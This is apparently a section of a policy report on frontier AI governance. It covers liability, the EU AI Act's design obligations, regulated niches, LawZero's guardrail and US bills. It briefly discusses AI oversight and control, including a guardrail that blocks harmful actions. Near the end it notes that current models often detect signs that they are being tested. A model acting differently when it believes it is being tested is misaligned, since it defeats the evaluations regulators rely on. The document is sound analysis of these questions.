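Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. The reply is strongest where regulators don't know which designs are safe, because liability lets developers look for the cheapest way to reduce risk. Liability therefore favours inspectable objectives only if they turn out to be the cheapest way.

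Weil would add strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). (The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.) Compulsory insurance would help most with small developers. A start-up worth $100 million could lose at most $100 million from a $5 billion accident, but its insurer would have to pay up to the policy limit and so would have a reason to examine the system first. A $10 billion policy for the developer worth $1 trillion would add nothing to what victims could collect from the company itself.

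An insurer that had to cover such a start-up could not rely on past claims, so evidence about the design might affect the premium. But the law would have to require insurers to take part, since many are now withdrawing. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a market because the lack of one could slow AI adoption. Insurers that did take part could still require strict limits and extensive tests, as AIUC does now, and accept any design that passed, inspectable or not.

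## Do the EU AI Act's high-risk obligations favour inspectable objectives?

Insurers and courts mostly judge a system by what it has done. The European Union's AI Act also regulates how companies build and document some AI systems, and one of its annexes covers what a system "is designed to optimise for". If these requirements are harder or more expensive to meet for end-to-end systems, the Act will give inspectable designs an advantage that insurers have not given them.

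In the Act, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the provider, and an organisation that uses it is the deployer. Most duties that concern design fall on the provider.

### Which uses are high-risk

The Act's heavier obligations apply to high-risk systems, which it classifies by use rather than design. Annex III lists uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

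Cars and aircraft fall mainly under their own safety laws. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to them directly, and the EU plans to write matching requirements into each sector's laws. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into this group too. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law by August 2, 2028. Vehicle approval therefore matters more than the AI Act for a driving planner like PDM-Closed, while the port's yard trucks would probably come under the machinery rules.

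### When the obligations start

The high-risk obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

A system that is on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider can go on selling new copies. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.) If an end-to-end product is exempt and a new inspectable rival is not, only the rival pays for compliance, so the compliance term in the break-even condition works against the inspectable design. It is unclear whether changing one weight in a written score, or retraining a network on newer data, would count as a significant change.

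The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A part that only improves performance or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. Smaller companies may document their systems on a simplified form. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is fair as far as design is concerned, because the Omnibus did not change the list of required documentation in Annex IV.

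### What the articles require

The European Commission publishes the amended Act online, including *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 13* on transparency, *Article 14* on human oversight and *Annex IV* on documentation. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises the logging rule, and artificialintelligenceact.eu carries *Article 15* on accuracy.

| Duty | Key words | How an end-to-end provider could comply |
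|---|---|---|
| Risk management | "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | Test the network against them |
| Documentation | "what the system is designed to optimise for" | State what it trained the network to do |
| Logging | "automatically record logs" | Record inputs, outputs and software version |
| Transparency | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | Add a tool that explains results |
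| Human oversight | "disregard, override or reverse the output" | Let a person reject any result |
| Accuracy | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Report test results |

So an end-to-end system could probably comply with all six, though some of the wording favours inspectable objectives. Article 9 requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, which seems like a reason to use an inspectable objective if it would remove a risk. But the duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, and the provider may leave any remaining risk that it judges acceptable.

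Article 13 requires providers to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability may have little to describe. The general duty to make output interpretable still applies. *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also says that deployers should be able to understand how a system works, but recitals only help courts interpret the articles and don't create duties.

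The accuracy rule could count against an inspectable design. Article 8, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires providers to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If end-to-end systems became much more accurate at some task, the provider of an inspectable system might have to justify its lower accuracy.

### What a system is "designed to optimise for"

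Annex IV comes closest to asking for an objective. The provider must describe the system's general logic, its key design choices and the reasons for them, what it is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". With a written score, the provider can copy out the formula and explain the weights. With an end-to-end network, the obvious answer is the training loss, the formula that training minimises. For a network that learns to imitate a company's past shortlisting decisions, a common choice is

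$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the recruiters shortlisted applicant $i$ and 0 if they didn't, and $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to a shortlisting. The same formula would serve for a spam filter or a pedestrian detector. Everything specific to hiring is in the $y_i$, so an authority that received only the formula would learn almost nothing.

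The documentation has to show that the system complies and give authorities what they need to check this, so a bare formula for the objective should not be enough. A better description would be that the system predicts which applicants the company's recruiters would have shortlisted, based on their decisions over the past ten years. Authorities could then ask whether those recruiters were biased. But this description covers only the training target, so it wouldn't reveal goal misgeneralization.

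Annex IV probably does not require an objective that the system uses at run time. It refers to what the system is *designed* to optimise for, which concerns the designers' intentions, and the whole list applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system". Annex XI, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, uses nearly the same words for general-purpose models, in an item about the model and its training process. Those models are trained networks with no separate objective to consult. If the words required a run-time objective, no current frontier model could comply, and it is hard to believe that lawmakers meant that.

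The phrase about parameters best supports the stricter reading. Nobody can state the relevance of each of a billion weights, but the provider of a written score can state the relevance of each line. However, "parameters" can also mean broad factors such as experience and qualifications, whose influence a provider can estimate by testing. No court has had to decide between these readings, and the duty doesn't yet apply to most systems.

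### A system that ranks job applicants

The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters as high-risk, even if the recruiters can override it. A tool that only files information from CVs in a searchable database is exempt. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* likewise concludes from the Commission's draft guidelines that adding a human to the process doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

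Suppose one provider builds a ranking tool with a written score. A network reads each CV and extracts the number of matching skills $s$, the years of relevant experience $y$ and the years of any career gap $g$. The tool then ranks applicants by

$$\text{score} = 3s + 2y - 4g$$

The weights and applicants in this example are invented. One applicant has six matching skills, five years' experience and no gap, and scores 18 + 10 = 28. Another has seven skills, the same experience and a two-year gap, and scores 21 + 10 − 8 = 23. Anyone reviewing the formula can see that it will lower the scores of people who took time off to raise children. The provider can remove the gap term in a minute, which raises the second applicant's score to 31 and puts them ahead.

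A second provider trains one network on ten years of CVs and shortlisting decisions. If the recruiters marked people down for employment gaps, the network has probably learned to do so too. The provider can check by comparing the scores of 1,000 test CVs with those of copies in which the gaps are closed, but only if somebody thinks to test for gaps. Correcting the fault means changing the training data or method, then testing again for new faults.

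| What the provider needs | Written score | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Risk review | Check each term, then test | Test for each suspected bias |
| Data records | Data used to train and test the CV reader | CVs and ten years of hiring decisions |
| Statement of what it optimises for | Formula, weights and reasons | Training target and reasons |
| Logs | Each term and the total | Input, score and version |
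| Instructions for recruiters | What each term means | How far to trust the explanation tool |
| Oversight | Override, stop button, guidance | The same |
| Accuracy | Test results | Test results |

The written score saves effort mostly in the first five rows. Its provider has no past hiring decisions to justify and doesn't need to build an explanation tool or check that the tool is right. The provider must still do just as much accuracy testing and monitoring after sale. The CV reader is also still a neural network. If it finds only five of seven skills in a CV with a foreign layout, that applicant loses six points, and inspecting the formula won't reveal the error.

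A provider could save more by asking applicants to fill in a form, because then it wouldn't need the CV reader. If a system involves no training, the Act's data-quality rules cover only the test data. A system that simple might even fall outside the Act, because the definition of an AI system covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and adding up three numbers from a form may not count as inference. But the Omnibus has a category for "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems", so some hand-built systems clearly do count as AI, and it is doubtful how much a provider could rely on this argument.

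### Does the Act favour the written score?

Human oversight is a better reason than cheaper paperwork to think the high-risk obligations favour inspectable objectives. Article 14 requires that the people supervising a system can correctly interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. If a recruiter sees that a candidate's score is made up of 21, 10 and −8, they can notice that the −8 comes from parental leave and reverse it. With only a rank of 60th out of 400, they have to start again from the CV. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a similar concern, that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

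But the Act doesn't require oversight of that quality. Under Article 14, interpreting the output correctly means taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", and those may be poor. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. A provider could perhaps meet its share with a warning and some training material. A readable score won't help a busy recruiter much either. At two minutes each, 400 applications take more than 13 hours, so most recruiters will look closely only at the top of the list.

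The case that the Act is neutral seems stronger overall. Its definition of an AI system covers "explicit or implicit objectives" without distinguishing between them. Within Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor, so the provider of a ranking tool checks its own compliance, and an authority may never read the file. Much of the checking is testing results. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as a way to meet Article 13, which suggests providers can keep the network and explain it afterwards. Rudin's objection that such explanations can be wrong applies here too, but the Act doesn't rule them out.

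The Omnibus sorts systems by technique in one place, a new Annex XIV, which has separate codes for search and optimisation, several kinds of machine learning, and generative AI. The codes specify which systems an outside assessor is competent to examine, but they don't lighten the requirements for any system. A planner with a learned detector and a written cost function might need an assessor qualified under two codes, which would be a small disadvantage.

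### Why the missing standards matter

The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards will supply the detail. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the new dates give the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards for the AI Act. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is also to request further standards that cover the AI Act and product safety laws together.

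In aviation, the tracing rules in the DO-178C standard kept neural networks out of the most critical software. A European standard could similarly exclude end-to-end systems if it required, for instance, that providers trace every ranking to stated criteria. If it allowed heatmaps or a list of influential factors, end-to-end providers could comply easily. Companies that build and sell the systems usually help write the standards, and few that sell end-to-end systems would support a rule that excluded their own products.

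### The right to an explanation

Under *Article 86* (European Commission edition), people seriously affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can also obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't extend to critical infrastructure.

Article 86's right to an explanation has applied since August 2, 2026, because the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear who can use the right before then. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 86 therefore matters most where a person makes the final decision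 with a system's help, as recruiters usually do.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

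This helps inspectable designs less than one might expect. The provider of the written score can't send the applicant only the formula $3s + 2y - 4g$. It has to say something like "your two-year gap lowered your score by eight points, and without it you would have ranked third". An end-to-end provider can produce much the same sentence by removing the gap from the CV and running the network again. The two explanations differ in how fully they show what was "actually applied". The written score's explanation is the calculation itself, while the network's provider knows that the gap mattered but not why, or what else did.

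### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs vary widely. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850–40,400 for certain systems. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives about €29,300 per system per year.

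That last figure closely matches the estimate in a 2021 study that the think tank CEPS led for the Commission, which was €29,277 a year for a system costing €170,000. The study assumed that the company was doing none of the required work already, so a company already doing some of it would pay less.

| Requirement | Yearly cost in the 2021 study |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
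| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |

If a written score halved the last three items, which is a guess, it would save €5,390 a year. For a ranking tool whose work is worth €500,000 a year to buyers, that would raise the break-even penalty by 1.1 percentage points. For one worth €5 million, it would add only 0.1 points, because the cost is per system, not per customer. The saving therefore matters mostly to small providers, but the simplified form they can now use makes the saving smaller.

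Compliance costs of this size are also small compared with the loss of a sale. If a recruiter's employer thinks the end-to-end tool finds noticeably better people, a difference of a few thousand euros won't change its choice. Avoiding lawsuits, including those under the new Product Liability Directive, could save more, but that depends on the courts.

### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

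The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must prepare technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes "the architecture and number of parameters", the training methods, information about the data and what the model is designed to optimise for. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers must describe the architecture but may choose any. They can describe the model's objective as predicting text and then producing answers that people rate highly.

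When a company builds a high-risk product on another developer's general-purpose model, the company and the developer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The Omnibus exempts suppliers of free, open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The maker of an applicant-ranking tool could therefore ask a model developer for test results, known weaknesses and access for its own tests. It could also ask for an inspectable objective, but the Act wouldn't oblige the developer to build one.

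## Can regulated niches change how frontier models are built?

A regulated niche is a market in which only products that meet a legal safety standard may compete. Flight software is one, and the port in the earlier example would become one if the law kept end-to-end trucks out of its yard. A design with an inspectable objective can survive in a regulated niche despite a large performance penalty, because its strongest rivals can't enter. But a niche does little to reduce the risks from general-purpose models unless it also changes how frontier developers build them.

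Regulated niches might change how frontier models are built if sales in them gave a frontier developer a reason to redesign its main model. Experience building inspectable designs could also make them cheap enough to compete without protection. Engineers could reuse components from the niche or take their skills to a frontier developer, and lawmakers could copy the niche's rules.

### How large the niche would have to be

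Suppose a frontier developer earns $R$ a year from ordinary customers and could earn $N$ more in a niche that requires an inspectable objective. Rebuilding its main model to qualify would cost it a share $x$ of its ordinary revenue, because the new model would perform worse. It could instead build a separate model for the niche at a cost of $F$ a year. Rebuilding the main model is the best choice only if

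$$xR \le \min(N, F)$$

If the loss is larger than $N$, the developer does better to ignore the niche. If it is larger than $F$, the developer does better to build the separate model and leave the main one unchanged.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Insulet, which makes the Omnipod insulin system, had revenue of about $2.1 billion in 2024, mostly from pumps and supplies rather than the controller. If a niche brought OpenAI as much as Insulet's entire revenue, OpenAI could accept losing at most about 4% of its main business's revenue to serve it. If OpenAI could instead serve the niche with a separate model costing $500 million a year (an invented figure), the limit would be 1%.

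A bigger niche raises $N$ but not $F$. A niche therefore has the most influence when it needs nearly all the capability of a frontier model, because a separate model would then be very expensive. Insulin control needs far less capability.

Niches are small next to frontier spending too. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies spending of about $21 billion in three months. If a niche the size of Insulet put a fifth of its revenue into research, it would spend $420 million a year, about as much as OpenAI spends in two days.

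### What spreads and what stays behind

In many industries, the cost of making a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If the drop is 20% and end-to-end systems have 50 times the cumulative output of inspectable ones (both figures are invented), the end-to-end systems are 5.6 doublings ahead. They would then cost 28% as much to make as inspectable systems, assuming both designs started at the same cost. Experience in the niche narrows this gap only while the niche grows faster than the rest of the market.

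Parts of a niche design can spread without that kind of growth, but a written objective is one of the hardest parts to reuse. A cost function for blood glucose, for example, has no use in a chatbot. Run-time monitors and tools for checking code are easier to reuse, so frontier developers are more likely to borrow a niche's validation layer than its objective.

Staff face a similar obstacle. An engineer who has spent ten years tuning cost functions can join a frontier developer, but the developer has no planner to tune, so the engineer will probably end up writing tests or safety cases.

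Lawmakers can easily copy a rule, but the rules for cars, medical devices and hiring software mostly require tests and documents, which developers of end-to-end systems can supply. The EU's duties on general-purpose models already follow that pattern. Regulators can also adapt to mainstream technology. Aviation authorities eventually worked out how to accept multicore processors, and chip makers did not go back to single cores for aircraft.

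### When the developer moves first

Most companies in a niche would not build a model from nothing. They would adapt one from a frontier developer, and a rule that applied only to them could change what the developer does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety. The developer and a domain specialist agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to safety level $s_0$, and the specialist raises it to $s_1$ and sells it. Their payoffs are

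$$U_{\text{dev}} = \delta r s_1 - c_0 s_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{spec}} = (1-\delta) r s_1 - c_1 (s_1 - s_0)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the developer's share of the revenue. Safer products sell better in this model, and $r$ is the revenue from each unit of safety in the finished product. Because of the squared terms, each further improvement costs more than the last.

If $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1 and the developer and specialist split the revenue equally, then with no rule the developer stops at a safety level of 0.25, because more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5.

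Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the level it already had. The developer can now leave all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist still comes out slightly ahead, because the work costs 0.240 and its half of the revenue is 0.245. The developer also gets 0.245, up from 0.188, and the product is less safe than before. Without the rule, the developer would lose by doing no safety work, because the specialist would add only 0.25 and the developer's income would fall to 0.125.

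| Minimum safety level | Developer's work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split in which both sides get something, some weak rule backfires like this. Under the formulas above, with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and the worst would lower safety by a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't lower safety.

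Strict rules on both companies double safety in this example and leave both better off than no rule. The companies could not get the same result by promising each other to do the work. Once the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 (0.313 instead of 0.250), and the developer would be left with 0.125. A developer that foresees this won't do the work. The law makes the promise believable, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. But the developer earns most in the third row, where a strict rule falls on its customers alone, which suggests that a frontier developer would ask for that kind of rule.

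In another version of the paper's simulation, the companies invested in performance as well as safety. When only the specialist faced a rule, the developer put all its effort into performance and left the specialist to bring the product up to standard. If real markets work like this, regulating a niche shifts safety work from frontier developers to specialists.

### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Tsoy's model of October 2026 has one model provider and several firms. The provider does its safety work first and then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then add their own safety work and compete for customers. In this model, a safety requirement on the firms never reduces safety. A requirement below what they would do anyway changes nothing, and a higher one raises total safety without reducing the provider's own safety work.

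Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain alone seems enough to explain it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the revenue split before the developer invests, so a developer that skimps keeps its share while the specialist pays for the missing work. In Tsoy's, firms know how safe the AI model is before they agree the fee, and they pay less for one that needs more work.

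The backfiring disappears from the worked example if the only change is that the specialist pays a fixed fee, agreed after the developer has finished, that divides the remaining gains equally. The specialist then keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 0.5. The developer still adds 0.25, because each unit of its work raises the fee by half a unit. The product's safety therefore reaches 0.75. A minimum of 0.74 changes nothing, because the developer would only lower its own fee by doing less. There is still only one specialist, so this result does not depend on competition between specialists.

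Ordinary sales of frontier models look more like Tsoy's version, because customers can test a model before they pay for it. A long partnership signed before the model exists could look more like the other version if the contract also fixes the price.

Tsoy's model also gives a reason to care how many firms a niche contains. The provider's safety work helps all its customers at once. With subscription fees, and while the firms are also adding work of their own, the amount of safety data it collects is proportional to

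$$m^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

where $m$ is the number of firms and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to their tasks. If $\rho$ is 0.5, doubling the number of firms quadruples the data. A niche with a handful of firms would barely register.

Both models treat safety as an amount that companies can buy, and neither has a term for the type of design. If a rule required an inspectable objective, a specialist could build a planner that scores plans by a written rule and uses a frontier model only to forecast each plan's results. That might be a good product for the niche, but the frontier model's developer would not have to change the model.

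### A reactor that spread and a kernel that mostly didn't

The best precedent for a niche design taking over an industry is the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. The US Navy paid to develop it under Admiral Hyman Rickover because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines. The submarine Nautilus first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover then ran the construction of the civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957 with a reactor adapted from a design for an aircraft carrier. Westinghouse built the reactors for both Nautilus and Shippingport. In the 1960s American manufacturers sold complete light-water stations at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but gained experience that makers of rival designs lacked. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Light-water reactors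 now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors.

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that this head start decided the outcome even though many engineers thought other designs were better. The case offers some hope that a protected design can win despite a performance penalty, but there was no market for nuclear electricity when the Navy started, so its orders made up nearly the whole industry. An inspectable AI design would have to displace products that already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The Navy also chose its reactor for submarines, and power stations inherited that choice whether or not it suited them.

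The seL4 microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with each other. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. Writing the kernel took about two person-years and the proof about 20, including work on tools and methods. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take six, so here experience did seem to reduce the work needed.

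The US defence research agency DARPA then paid for seL4 to go into a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Attackers given control of one part of its mission computer could not break into the rest. Users also give up little speed by choosing seL4. Yet it has stayed mostly in defence and other specialised systems, while an unverified relative, OKL4, shipped in more than a billion phones. OKL4 had the advantage of coming first, but phone makers did not switch when seL4's proof became available.

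The main obstacles to seL4's adoption lay outside the kernel. A company that wants to use it has to find or write drivers, file systems and applications, and has to redo part of the proof if it changes the kernel. Most buyers of phones and laptops never asked for a proof. An inspectable planner could face similar obstacles even with no performance penalty, if developers had built all their tools for end-to-end models.

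### AMI Labs and "FDA-certifiable" agents

Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), in Paris, is the best-funded attempt to build general systems that plan towards an explicit objective. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun founded it after leaving Meta because he thinks large language models are a dead end. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

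AMI works on world models, which predict how a situation will change and what each action would lead to. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup* quotes the company saying its systems will plan sequences of actions "under real-world constraints". LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a design of this kind, in which a planner searches for actions that a separate cost module scores low. One part of that module is written by engineers and fixed, and another is a trained critic. The written part would count as an inspectable objective, but the critic and the world model would be networks that nobody can read. If LeCun is right about language models, such systems will outperform them and won't need a regulated niche.

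AMI's plans include a regulated niche, healthcare. Nabla (2025), which makes an AI assistant for doctors, announced an exclusive partnership that gives it first access to AMI's world models. It hopes to be the first to bring "FDA-certifiable" agents to the field. In *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (Groll, Raison and Lebrun, 2026), Nabla's founders describe the aim as safe and auditable agents. But the FDA does not certify software as auditable, and it judges medical software mostly by tests.

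Nabla's agents may also differ less from current designs than the partnership suggests. Groll, Nabla's chief operating officer, told AMIA, an association for medical informatics, that the agents would use both world models and existing language models. How far such an agent's objective could be inspected would depend on which of the two chose its actions.

AMI has not said what it will sell. Michael Rabbat, one of its vice presidents, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that world model companies keep quiet so that competitors can't copy them or get to market first.

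LeCun also still publishes with colleagues at New York University. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. Such adjustment could reduce the performance penalty of planners, but it would make approval harder, since the FDA reviews a fixed version of a device and a device using this model would keep changing.

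### Safeguarded AI and LawZero

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. Its director, David Dalrymple, set out the approach with colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). People write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. An AI system then proposes a plan together with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof before the plan is carried out. In an electricity grid, the specification might require that no line carries more than its rated load.

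People can read and edit the specification, but it only rules plans out, so the approach is a strong kind of validation layer. It also relies on AI to write the proofs, which could remove much of the work that seL4's developers faced. The hard part is modeling the world. Engineers can write a model of a grid, but nobody has written one that covers everything a general-purpose assistant might affect.

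Yoshua Bengio, who became the programme's scientific director in 2024, founded the nonprofit LawZero a year later. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the two countries have since committed C$300 million for research staff, a Berlin office and computing in Canada, although LawZero (2026) says "up to" C$300 million.

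AMI's funding, ARIA's programme and the entire Canadian and German commitment total roughly US$1.3 billion, which OpenAI spends in about six days at its third-quarter rate.

LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for it. The system is built around a network that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The training data separate "someone claimed this" from "this is so", so that the network treats people's goals as facts to explain and does not adopt them. Training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. Ordinary code around the network takes any actions the system needs, and engineers can audit that code.

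The code includes a guardrail that works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It blocks an action if

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{act}}}{1-p_{\text{act}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{1-p_{\text{abstain}}} > \alpha$$

where each $p$ is the network's estimate of the chance of a specified harm. If acting raises that chance from 0.1% to 1% (invented figures), the left side is 2.3. The guardrail blocks the action with $\alpha$ at 2 and allows it with $\alpha$ at 3. In the example in *AI Safety* (2026), another AI system proposes to install a software patch, and the code can let it proceed, ask for more checks or human approval, or fall back on something safer.

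An engineer can change $\alpha$ or the list of harms without retraining, so this part passes the practical test for an inspectable objective. But the guardrail only blocks actions, and the probabilities come from a network that people can't read.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a network that would cause serious harm despite this guardrail. A dangerous network would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training pushes it towards that. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also assumes that the training data can be labelled in a particular way, and the paper gives requirements for this labelling but no finished algorithm.

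LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The argument relates accuracy to safety within one design and does not compare that design with a frontier model, so it does not show that the performance penalty is zero. The paper treats competitive performance as depending on separate assumptions. None of the three papers on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 reported tests of a trained Scientist AI, so nobody can yet say how large its penalty is.

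LawZero's immediate plan is to build a guardrail that attaches to existing models, and it hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. A guardrail is probably the easiest kind of component to spread because developers can add it without redesigning anything, but their own models would remain as hard to inspect as before.

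### Rules for frontier developers

Lawmakers could regulate frontier developers directly instead of regulating a niche. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

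| Proposal | What sets it apart | Likely effect on inspectable designs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Little, unless the government blocks a rival |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Depends on the evidence the regulator accepts |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on growth | Some gain if the design really prevents accidents |

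No provision in Transformer's comparison rewards an inspectable objective as such. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so any design that had fewer such accidents could bear a larger performance penalty and still break even. The Act would give developers a weaker incentive to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

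The same draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and the effect would depend on which models the limit covered. An inspectable design that needs ten times as much training compute as its rival is about seven months behind when everyone's effective compute grows 50× a year. If growth were limited to 5× for everyone, the lag would be 17 months. If the limit applied only to the leading models and the inspectable design could still grow at 50×, the gap would close in a year. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the growth rates used earlier, frontier models would by then have 30 to 350 times as much effective compute.

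The MONITOR Act could matter most, because a model without approval could not be released. That could put an inspectable design in the position of the port's inspectable truck under a ban on end-to-end trucks. Whether it did would depend on what evidence the regulator accepted. If the regulator accepted test results, as the FDA does, end-to-end models would keep passing, and approval would only add to their compliance costs. A regulator has some reason to want more than tests, since current models often detect signs that they are being tested. But if it required an objective it could read, it would have to refuse every frontier model now on sale and would come under great pressure to accept other evidence.
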